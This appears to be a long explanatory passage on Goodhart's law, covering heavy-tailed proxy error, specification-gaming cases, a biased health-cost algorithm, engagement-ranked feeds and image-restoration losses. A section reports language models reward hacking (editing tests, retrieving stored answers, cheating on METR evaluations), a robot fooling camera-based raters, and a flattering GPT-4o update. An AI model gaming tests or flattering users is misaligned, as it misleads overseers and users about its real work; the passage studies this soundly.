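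Independence is a strong assumption, since a meter may well err more on some kinds of fruit than on others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops this assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger, whatever the correlation between goal and error. Among the top scorers, though, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero. The paper calls this case benign because the goal keeps rising even as the proxy gets worse at telling the best candidates apart.

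### Heavy-tailed error

The result in the normal case depends on how rare large errors are. With a standard normal distribution, errors above 4 are about 700 times as rare as errors above 2, and errors above 8 are about 50 billion times as rare as errors above 4. Under a power law, each doubling of the error size makes errors rarer by the same factor, which may be as small as five or six. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution as one where the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. This includes power laws but not normal distributions.

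A simple case shows how a heavy tail affects selection. Half the seedlings are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. Each seedling's score is again its worth plus an error. The table gives the percentage of seedlings with a given score that are good, for four kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
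| Exponential, each extra unit 2.7 times rarer | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, an error twice as large 11 times rarer | 92% | 73% | 59% | 51% |
| Normal, but twice as spread out for bad seedlings | 67% | 14% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

To score 10, a good seedling needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. With normal error, 9 is over ten thousand times as likely as 10, so almost every seedling with that score is good. With exponential error, the smaller error is always 2.7 times as likely, so beyond a certain point a higher score doesn't make a seedling more likely to be good. With a power law, the two errors become closer to equally likely as scores grow. An error of 99 is barely more likely than an error of 100, so the seedlings that score 100 are close to a random sample of all seedlings. At a score of 2, the same power law gives the highest share of good seedlings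 in the table, so a breeder who checked only ordinary scores would have no warning of this problem.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved versions of the first three results. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and an independent error follows a power law, the goal rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply back to the average of the unselected population. Kwa and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter. If the goal has the heavier tail, the highest proxy scores come from items that are exceptional on the goal, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide.

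When errors follow a power law, the bad seedlings among the top scorers can even outscore the good ones on average. Among the seedlings in the table that score at least 10, the bad ones average 16.7 and the good ones 16.0. A bad seedling needs a larger error to reach 10, and large power-law errors tend to exceed the minimum needed by an amount proportional to that minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selection from the power-law case. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, a designer should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. That minimum is nearly half at a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% at 0.99, and the top 1% at 0.99995. Sucrose's correlation of 0.60 would not justify any selection. The rule comes from an approximation for small power-law errors and is much too strict when errors are normal, so it mainly shows how little a correlation guarantees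 when the tail of the error distribution is unknown.

The last row of the table gives the worst result, even though it has no heavy tail. When bad seedlings have more variable errors, the most extreme scores come almost entirely from them. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but choosing the action with the highest estimate leads to a loss about nine times in ten.

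In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved the general result that if a proxy's error is normally distributed and varies most for items at a particular level of quality, increasingly hard selection converges on items at that level, which may be worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where harder selection gave worse results on the true goal, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

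Researchers define weak and strong Goodhart effects differently. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls the effect weak when the goal's average stays below its maximum however strong the selection is, and strong when the average falls to its minimum. By that definition, the exponential and power-law rows are both weak, and the last row is strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm, so by their definition the power-law row is strong.

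In the strong case in the 2025 paper, the error has a heavy tail and depends on the goal, with the worst items having the largest errors. As the score threshold rises, the average goal falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold eventually cuts the average goal to a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to an eighth with a lighter one. So a heavier tail isn't always worse, and a designer needs to know which items have the large errors as well as how large they get.

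The evidence on real proxies is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. Scores for chatbot-written text looked roughly normally distributed, though one of the models gave ambiguous results on random strings of text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for. However, light-tailed scores only suggest that the error is light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are probably not independent in practice.

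Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. The researchers had only 32 answers to each question, so their result doesn't cover a search through thousands of answers.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

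*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail into four types. In one of these, regressional Goodhart, choosing high scores also means choosing high errors. This affects every inexact measure, but the table shows that its consequences range from mild disappointment to a complete loss of the goal.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, outside the range people observed. The plant's shared budget is an example. Sugar and worth rise together while the plant has resources to spare, but they stop rising together when the budget runs out. A breeder who studied only plants with spare resources would not learn this.

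Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses its link with the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' test scores raises the measure without teaching them anything. A breeder would have had the same problem if they had increased the tomato compound that tracked flavour but made no difference to how much people liked the fruit.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Growers paid by the sugar reading might similarly find ways to raise it without improving the fruit. This type is closest to Goodhart's own explanation, which relied on how people react to a target. The types can occur together, and an adversary often works by making one of the other three worse.

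### Why many imperfect proxies are safe

The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* starts from the surprising difficulty of building a simple model in which optimising a reasonable proxy is worse than doing nothing. If a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the option with the highest score will tend to have both high noise and high quality. The essay quotes John Maxwell's advice to keep "maximizing the heck out of that proxy" in that case. This advice does not cover heavy-tailed error, whose size is not roughly constant.

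The essay then considers a story about Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Whether the number of nails is a good proxy depends on the decision. It works well for deciding how many machines to install, because in the essay's example machines affect the output's value only by changing the number of nails. But it works badly for choosing the mould, because a smaller mould gives more nails by making each one smaller.

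The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on where the system starts. If somebody had picked the mould at random, it would be as likely to be too large as too small, and a factory making uselessly large nails would improve both their number and their size by shrinking the mould. The essay argues that real systems rarely start at random, because people usually make improvements that have no drawbacks as soon as they notice them. This leaves the system on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no quality can improve without another getting worse. Raising the proxy from there is certain to make something else worse.

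Even that sacrifice may be worthwhile. If a factory makes a few superb nails, pushing it to make more would help until the number passed the best balance between quantity and quality. The essay shows that harm requires both a trade-off and enough optimisation to pass the point where the trade is worthwhile, but it does not show that proxies are generally safe. The claim that most real systems start on the Pareto front is a guess based on how organisations behave. A strawberry variety never bred for flavour might be far from that front.

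The size of a proxy's largest error is a poor guide to its safety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies for the same small set of outputs, each of which overrates some output by as much as 0.9. One overrates bad outputs that are initially rare. Optimising it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40, still above its starting value. The other makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start.

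A proxy's errors can also affect how fast a model learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that a proxy may rank behaviours exactly as the goal does and still hinder training. If it gives nearly the same reward to everything the model currently does, the slope that training follows is almost flat. A proxy that exaggerates the differences would be less accurate but might train the model better.

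### What to find out before optimising

A designer can first find out what the proxy competes with. In strawberries, sugar competes with yield. Aroma may be less at risk than the plant example suggests, because a plant saves very little by making fewer volatiles. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies even when the saving is tiny, but it describes only the end of a process that most breeders will never complete. It also helps to know how far the proxy can rise before anything else has to shrink. For the plant in the example, that was 2.48 units of sugar.

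The size of the error's tail is harder to establish because ordinary samples contain few extreme errors. Gui and colleagues suggest taking items already known to be bad and plotting how quickly high scores become rare among them. If high scores become rare as fast as a normal distribution predicts, harder selection should keep helping. If they become rare only slowly, the highest-scoring items will include many bad ones. A designer can also have people judge the top-scoring items separately, since an average over all items would hide a problem confined to those few.

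How much either fault matters depends on the range of options. A breeder chooses among the seedlings in a field, but a program that writes text can search an enormous number of possible outputs, including many that nobody had in mind when choosing the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that sets two railway switches. One of the four possible settings makes two trains collide. If the proxy agrees exactly with people's values on the other three settings but gives the collision the highest score, the system will choose the collision. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and a single wrong score among them could be enough to make the system choose a harmful one.

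Cross and colleagues prove that when the options vary continuously, for any test of this kind, some proxy will pass and still score the worst outcome highest. This holds however closely the proxy has to match people's values, and on however large a share of outcomes. The proof takes the true values and adds a very narrow spike at the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues point out that such a proxy is unnatural, and that their theorem shows it exists without showing that training is likely to produce it. The theorem's relevance to real systems depends on how often training leaves spikes of this sort.

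Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, link the range of outcomes a system can reach to its capability. An untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, whatever its reward function. An extremely capable one could reach outcomes that look nothing like the present world, most of which would be worthless to people. Under the paper's assumptions, almost any fixed proxy that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities to the right degree gives safe and valuable results. The crucial assumption is that bad outcomes vastly outnumber good ones and that the system can reach them. This is far more plausible for a system acting freely in the world than for one choosing among a thousand seedlings.

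A test of the proxy should cover about as many options as the optimiser will search. Gui and colleagues calculate how much a hidden fault can matter if it affects only the top 0.1% of scores. When a system picks the best of 10 candidates, such a fault can change the average result by at most 1% of the goal's range. When the system picks the best of 1,000, the limit is 63%.

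## Noticing that the proxy and human judgement have parted: the standard cases

Designers can't tell from the loss alone that it has stopped tracking their goal, because training lowers it whether or not the results are any good. In the best-known cases, people found the problem by looking at something other than the loss. They caught the early cases by watching the system at work, but it took a study to find the problem in two systems already used by millions of people.

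### Three early cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But they trained it on the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in a circle timed to knock them over each time they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

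The game was part of an internal benchmark, so anyone who read only the score would have taken the agent for a superhuman racer until they watched the boat. The first link, from human judgement to the chosen measure, had failed. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. That assumption is reasonable for human players, since nearly all of them try to finish.

Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest version of a potential-based reward, each position has a value, and the agent receives the change in value as it moves. If a boat gains 10 points by passing a buoy, it loses those 10 points on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, every circle earned the boat points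 for three more targets. Researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute had met the same fault by 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

In an older example, from 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures in a virtual world. The goal was for them to walk or crawl to a target, but the selection rule rewarded reaching it by any means. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that reached the target by falling over, which was obvious to anyone watching. The measure was again at fault, but the fix was to make taller creatures start farther away rather than to change the measure.

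The third case is harder to catch by watching. In 2017 OpenAI used people's judgements of a robot's behaviour to train it to grasp objects, so the robot was optimised for the approval of evaluators who saw the scene through a camera. It placed its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the hand was holding the object. A side view would have revealed the problem, whereas collecting more ratings from the same camera would not.

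Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, classify such failures by the part of the evaluation that the system exploits. It may exploit surface features that raise the score, such as length, or shortcuts that reach an acceptable answer without doing the work. It may also exploit a judge's weaknesses, or the tests, tools and cameras through which the judge sees the work. The false grasp belongs in the last group because it exploited the camera's view. OpenAI's evaluators presumably knew what a grasp was, so the designer needed to change what the evaluators could see.

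### Breakout, where the score held

Training an agent to maximise a game's score often works. In Breakout, an Atari game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. An agent trained this way becomes very good at the game, and the score keeps tracking skill well beyond human level. The agent plays well, though not always as a person would want. Bricks farther back are worth more, so it tends to aim for them first, even when a person would rather finish the round quickly.

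The small size of Breakout's world can't fully explain why its score tracks skill, because CoastRunners is a small world too. The usual explanation is that a Breakout agent can only move a paddle, and unless the program has a bug, nothing it does with the paddle earns points without skill. But the games also differ in that a Breakout player has to clear the wall to get more bricks, while the CoastRunners targets came back by themselves. Agents have exploited repeatable rewards in other games too. In Road Runner, they have learned to get themselves killed near the end of the first level so that they can play it again for more points.

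A designer in a closed setting can therefore look for any behaviour that earns the same reward twice. An open setting, such as a hospital or a social network, has too many possible behaviours to check this way.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their other patients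 who scored above the 55th percentile.

The goal was to find the sickest patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs over the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race.

At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

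The algorithm still predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs went on to average $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A designer who checked the cost predictions separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong. The bias came from the gap between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, and more accurate cost predictions would have reproduced this difference more closely. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for it, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and a long history of lower trust in doctors.

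To see how much the choice of measure mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the quantity each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest, among patients it had not trained on. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
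|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what it was trained to find, but none does badly on the other targets. A designer could defend any of them on predictive accuracy alone, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

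The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients among those who qualify automatically, is less direct because it comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin.

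The doctors who had the final say corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

A count of chronic illnesses is a better proxy than cost, but it has a related weakness: it will be too low for anyone who rarely sees a doctor, because an illness enters the records only if it is diagnosed. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes the same problem in an attempt to predict strokes from medical records. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, although none of them makes sense as a cause of strokes. A stroke was recorded only if the patient reached a doctor and was diagnosed, so the model had largely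 learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. In 2023 Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. Engagement is a proxy if the goal is to show people what they want to see, but for a company that sells advertising, time on the platform may be closer to the goal itself. Whether the ranking fails therefore depends on whether it is judged by the users or the company.

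Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, relied on users' own judgement of the tweets they were shown. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

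Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement ranking, rating its tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. For political tweets the preference reversed, and they rated the engagement ranking's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content it did better on the proxy but worse on users' stated preferences. The engagement ranking's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and more hostility towards the other political side.

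Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference instead. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. A user might be happy with that, but someone who cares about public debate might not. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one avoided much of this problem.

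The differences in ratings are small, and they come from a single fortnight and a sample younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The re-ranking experiment also used only twenty tweets per person, about half of them already selected for engagement. Survey answers are themselves a proxy, and economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say they want.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with their own, at 0.30 on average. Among those posts, the values that X's engagement-based algorithm promoted had a correlation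 of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Replies fitted less well, and Democrats' replies went on average to posts that conflicted with their values, probably because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if every other action counted as one like, replies would supply about two thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this explanation with an experiment, and their engagement data came from only 149 people.

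People can enjoy a platform just as much when its feed is less divisive. In a two-month experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, and a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

### Language models that pass tests without doing the task

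Developers often train and test language models on programming tasks that a computer can score, for example by counting the tests passed. The goal is a program that does what the user asked for, but a model can also raise its score by editing the tests or by finding a stored copy of the answer and returning it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often OpenAI's o3 model engaged in reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a rate of 0.7% of attempts on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. The rate was roughly 30% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every attempt at one of those tasks. METR's staff found cases by reading high-scoring attempts and by having other models flag suspicious ones.

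The difference between the two sets of tasks may help explain the cause. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may have alerted the model to that possibility. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model on them with different supporting software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

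By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The larger figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR usually counts cheating as failure. By that rule, the automatic scores alone would have overstated the model's time horizon more than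 twentyfold.

Some cases are harder to classify. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a review by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful repairs as cases where Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A company that wants its software fixed may be content with that, since programmers often look up known solutions. But the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can solve new problems, and those successes are very weak evidence that it can.

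### A procedure for checking

A designer can build a routine check from these cases, starting with a set of human judgements that are never used in training. For the strawberry breeder, these would be tasting scores that play no part in choosing plants. The check protects against a bad measure only if the judges can see what matters, which OpenAI's evaluators could not. The judgements also become less reliable as a check the more they are used to make choices, because a breeder who keeps whichever of fifty lines the tasters like best has made their scores a target too.

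During training, the designer should plot the judgements beside the loss. If the loss keeps improving while the judgements level off or get worse, further training on that loss is wasted or harmful. This can happen when a language model trains for too long against a reward model. Detecting a small decline requires a large panel. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.18 standard deviations, the size of the gap for political tweets, a designer needs nearly 500 independent judgements at each of the two points being compared. For a fall of half a standard deviation, about 63 at each point are enough.

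The plot can also show no sign of a problem at any point if the measure was biased from the start. Because costs correlate with illness, a model that gets better at predicting costs will usually also get better at finding sick patients. Both curves would improve while the model continued to underestimate how sick Black patients are.

Reading the highest-scoring outputs first is a quick way to find rare faults. If a model cheats in 0.7% of its attempts, someone who reads 100 attempts at random has about an even chance of seeing no cheating. Cheating is likely to be much more common among the top-scoring attempts. Thomas mentions essay-grading software that gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. A teacher would notice this on reading the first few top-rated essays.

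But the harm is sometimes among cases with lower scores. An expensive patient with a high risk score would not look odd. The health algorithm failed sick people whose scores were just below the threshold, so a reviewer should read some of those files too. Finished work may also look fine when the fault lies in how the system produced it. If a model retrieves a software repair instead of writing it, every line can be correct, and a reviewer can tell where the repair came from only by reading a log of the model's actions.

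Comparing groups can reveal a fault that is invisible in any single case, provided the designer compares them on something closer to the goal than the loss is. Comparing illnesses by race exposed the fault in the health algorithm, which comparing costs would have missed. The groups can also be kinds of tweet. In the Twitter audit, the average over all tweets slightly favoured the engagement ranking and hid the result for political ones. This check can find only differences between groups that somebody thought to record. Thomas recommends involving experts in the field and the people a system will affect most, who may know what the data lack. Thomas argues that most teachers could have predicted what would happen when American schools began to judge them mainly by their pupils' test scores.

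These checks need repeating after release, because the system will meet new cases and people will adapt to it. Some faults appear only then. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. Checks after release can also miss faults, because the system may have changed the baseline the designer compares it with. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the engagement ranking has shown them, so over time their chronological feeds also reflect the ranking. A platform could keep a small group of users on a chronological feed from the day they join, but they would still see posts that other people wrote to suit the ranking.

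## Adding terms to the loss

When a check shows that a loss leaves out something people care about, the usual repair is to measure the missing quality and add it to the loss. The result is a weighted sum:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Each L on the right is a term, which is a complete loss in itself, and each w is that term's weight. Gradient descent works on the sum as it does on a single loss, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. If two terms pull an adjustable number in opposite directions, training settles where their weighted slopes cancel. Suppose one term is (v − 100)² and another is (v − 200)². Training ends at v = 150 if the weights are equal, and at v = 125 if the first term has three times the weight of the second, so neither term reaches its lowest value in either case.

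### More terms for the plant

In the earlier plant example, sugar, aroma and firmness compete for a limited budget. Selecting for sugar alone changed the plant from (3, 3, 3), worth 9, to (6.93, 0, 0), worth 6.93.

Suppose the breeder buys an instrument that measures aroma, then selects for sugar plus aroma, so that the loss is −(sugar + aroma). At first, spare resources let both qualities rise to about 4.42 while firmness stays at 3, and the plant is worth 11.83. After that, they can rise only if firmness falls, and selection ends at (4.90, 4.90, 0), worth 9.80. That is better than the starting plant and the 6.93 reached by selecting for sugar alone, but the fruit has no firmness left, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies for any omitted quality. With firmness as a third term, selection ends at (4, 4, 4), worth 12, the best possible plant.

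Even there, each quality is only 4, although any one alone could reach 6.93. The extra terms repaired the omission, but the trade-off remains because it comes from the plant's budget, which no change to the loss can enlarge.

An added term also has to measure something people care about. In strawberries, volatile compounds met this requirement because they improved predictions of how much people would like the fruit. The breeder must then decide separately how much weight to give each term.

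### Why squared error blurs images

Image restoration recovers a clean, detailed picture from a noisy, blurred or shrunken one. Researchers have tried many combinations of loss terms for it, and they can compare each result with the original picture. The best-studied version is super-resolution, which enlarges a small image. If a photograph is shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, one pixel remains for every sixteen. Many different originals would give the same small image, so the model has to choose among them.

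The traditional loss is the average squared difference between the restored pixels and the original ones. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose that, given the small image, a pixel on the edge of a stripe is equally likely to have been black or white. A guess of 127.5 is always off by 127.5, so its squared error is 16,256. A guess of 0 or 255 is right half the time and off by 255 otherwise, so its expected squared error is 32,513. Squared error therefore trains the model to output grey, even though the original pixel was either black or white.

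The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. For a whole image, this is the average of all the originals that fit the input. Averaging thousands of sharp pictures of grass, each with its blades in slightly different places, gives a green smear. The loss causes this blur, so a larger model with more training data would only come closer to that average.

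A loss that forbids averaging can also go wrong. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) added noise to pictures from a collection of handwritten digits in which about one picture in eleven was blank, then tried to recover the originals. Minimising squared error gave blurry digits. Always choosing the most probable original, which minimises the chance of being wrong, gave more and more blanks as the noise increased. Any particular handwritten 7 was very rare in the collection, so a blank was often the most probable original.

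### Terms for texture and realism

In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) replaced pixel error with two other terms. Their system, SRGAN, enlarges images fourfold in each direction.

One added term is a feature-based loss, often called a perceptual loss. It passes the restored image and the original through VGG, an existing object-recognition network, and takes the squared difference between the network's internal responses to them. These responses depend less on the exact position of each pixel than the pixel error does, so if every blade of grass is one pixel out of place, the pixel error may be large while the responses barely change.

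The other is an adversarial term. It uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish restored images from real photographs and outputs the probability D that an image is real. The term is −log D, which is 4.6 when the discriminator gives the image a 1% chance of being real and 0.69 when it gives a 50% chance. The two networks train in alternation, so as the restored images improve, the discriminator learns to detect subtler faults. This lets the term penalise visible flaws that the designer never listed. But the discriminator in SRGAN only assesses whether an image looks real, so a real photograph of the wrong building would also get a low loss. The feature-based term keeps the output close to the correct image.

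The complete loss is:

L = L(features) + 0.001 × L(adversarial)

The terms have different units, so the weight of 0.001 doesn't mean that realism counts for a thousandth as much as content. Ledig and colleagues had already multiplied the feature term by about 0.006 to make it similar in size to pixel error.

They compared several losses on a standard set of 14 images. Accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses squared error in decibels. A higher PSNR is better, and a gain of 3 decibels means roughly half the squared error. The opinion score is the average of 26 people's ratings of image quality, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

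| Terms in the loss | PSNR (decibels) | Opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| Features from early layers, with a tiny smoothing term | 27.19 | 3.15 |
| Pixel error + adversarial | 26.92 | 3.43 |
| Features from early layers + adversarial | 26.44 | 3.57 |
| Features from late layers + adversarial (SRGAN) | 26.02 | 3.72 |

The two columns rank the losses in opposite orders. The original photographs scored 4.32, so SRGAN closed more than half of the gap between the originals and the images produced by training on pixel error. The pattern was less clear on a set of only five images, where no loss was significantly better than all the others.

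On a larger set of 100 images, SRGAN had a PSNR of 25.16 and an opinion score of 3.56. The model trained on pixel error had a higher PSNR, 27.58, but a lower opinion score, 2.29. Bicubic interpolation, a simple formula that fills in missing pixels smoothly, had a PSNR of 25.94 and an opinion score of 1.47. A designer who looked only at PSNR would have preferred even bicubic interpolation to SRGAN, although people rated the interpolated images close to the lowest possible score.

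The terms also interfered with each other. Pixel error favours the smooth average and the adversarial term favours sharp texture, so the model trained on both still produced rather smooth images. A minority had small artefacts, which Ledig and colleagues attribute partly to this competition.

### The trade-off between accuracy and natural appearance

Blau and Michaeli proved that replacing PSNR with a better measure of accuracy cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and people's ratings shown in the table.

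They define two quantities. Distortion is the average difference between a restored image and its own original, by any measure the designer likes. Perceptual quality ignores the individual originals and depends on how closely the restored images, taken together, match the statistics of real ones. It corresponds to a test in which an observer sees one image, equally likely to be real or restored, and says which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability

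½ + ½d

where d is a distance between the two collections. It is 0 if they are statistically identical, so that the observer can only toss a coin, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Blau and Michaeli then consider the smallest distance that any restorer can achieve while keeping distortion at or below D:

P(D) = min d(real, restored), subject to average distortion ≤ D

They prove that P(D) never rises as D increases, and that it is convex for nearly all the usual distances. The sloping part of the curve is a Pareto front, so a restorer on it can become more accurate only by making its output look less natural. When a restorer is already close to the best possible accuracy, a small further gain requires a large loss of realism, and the reverse holds near the best possible realism.

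The curve slopes because a restorer that minimises distortion picks the answer with the lowest expected distortion for each input separately, and nothing makes these answers as varied as real images. Suppose a pixel is white with probability 0.6 and black with probability 0.4, and distortion is the chance of being wrong. Always answering white is wrong 40% of the time, but it produces no black pixels. To match the real proportions, the restorer would have to answer black 40% of the time without knowing when the pixel is black, and it would then be wrong 48% of the time. The curve is convex because a designer can choose at random between two restorers, with any weights. The resulting distortion is the weighted average of their distortions, and the resulting distance is no greater than the same weighted average of their distances.

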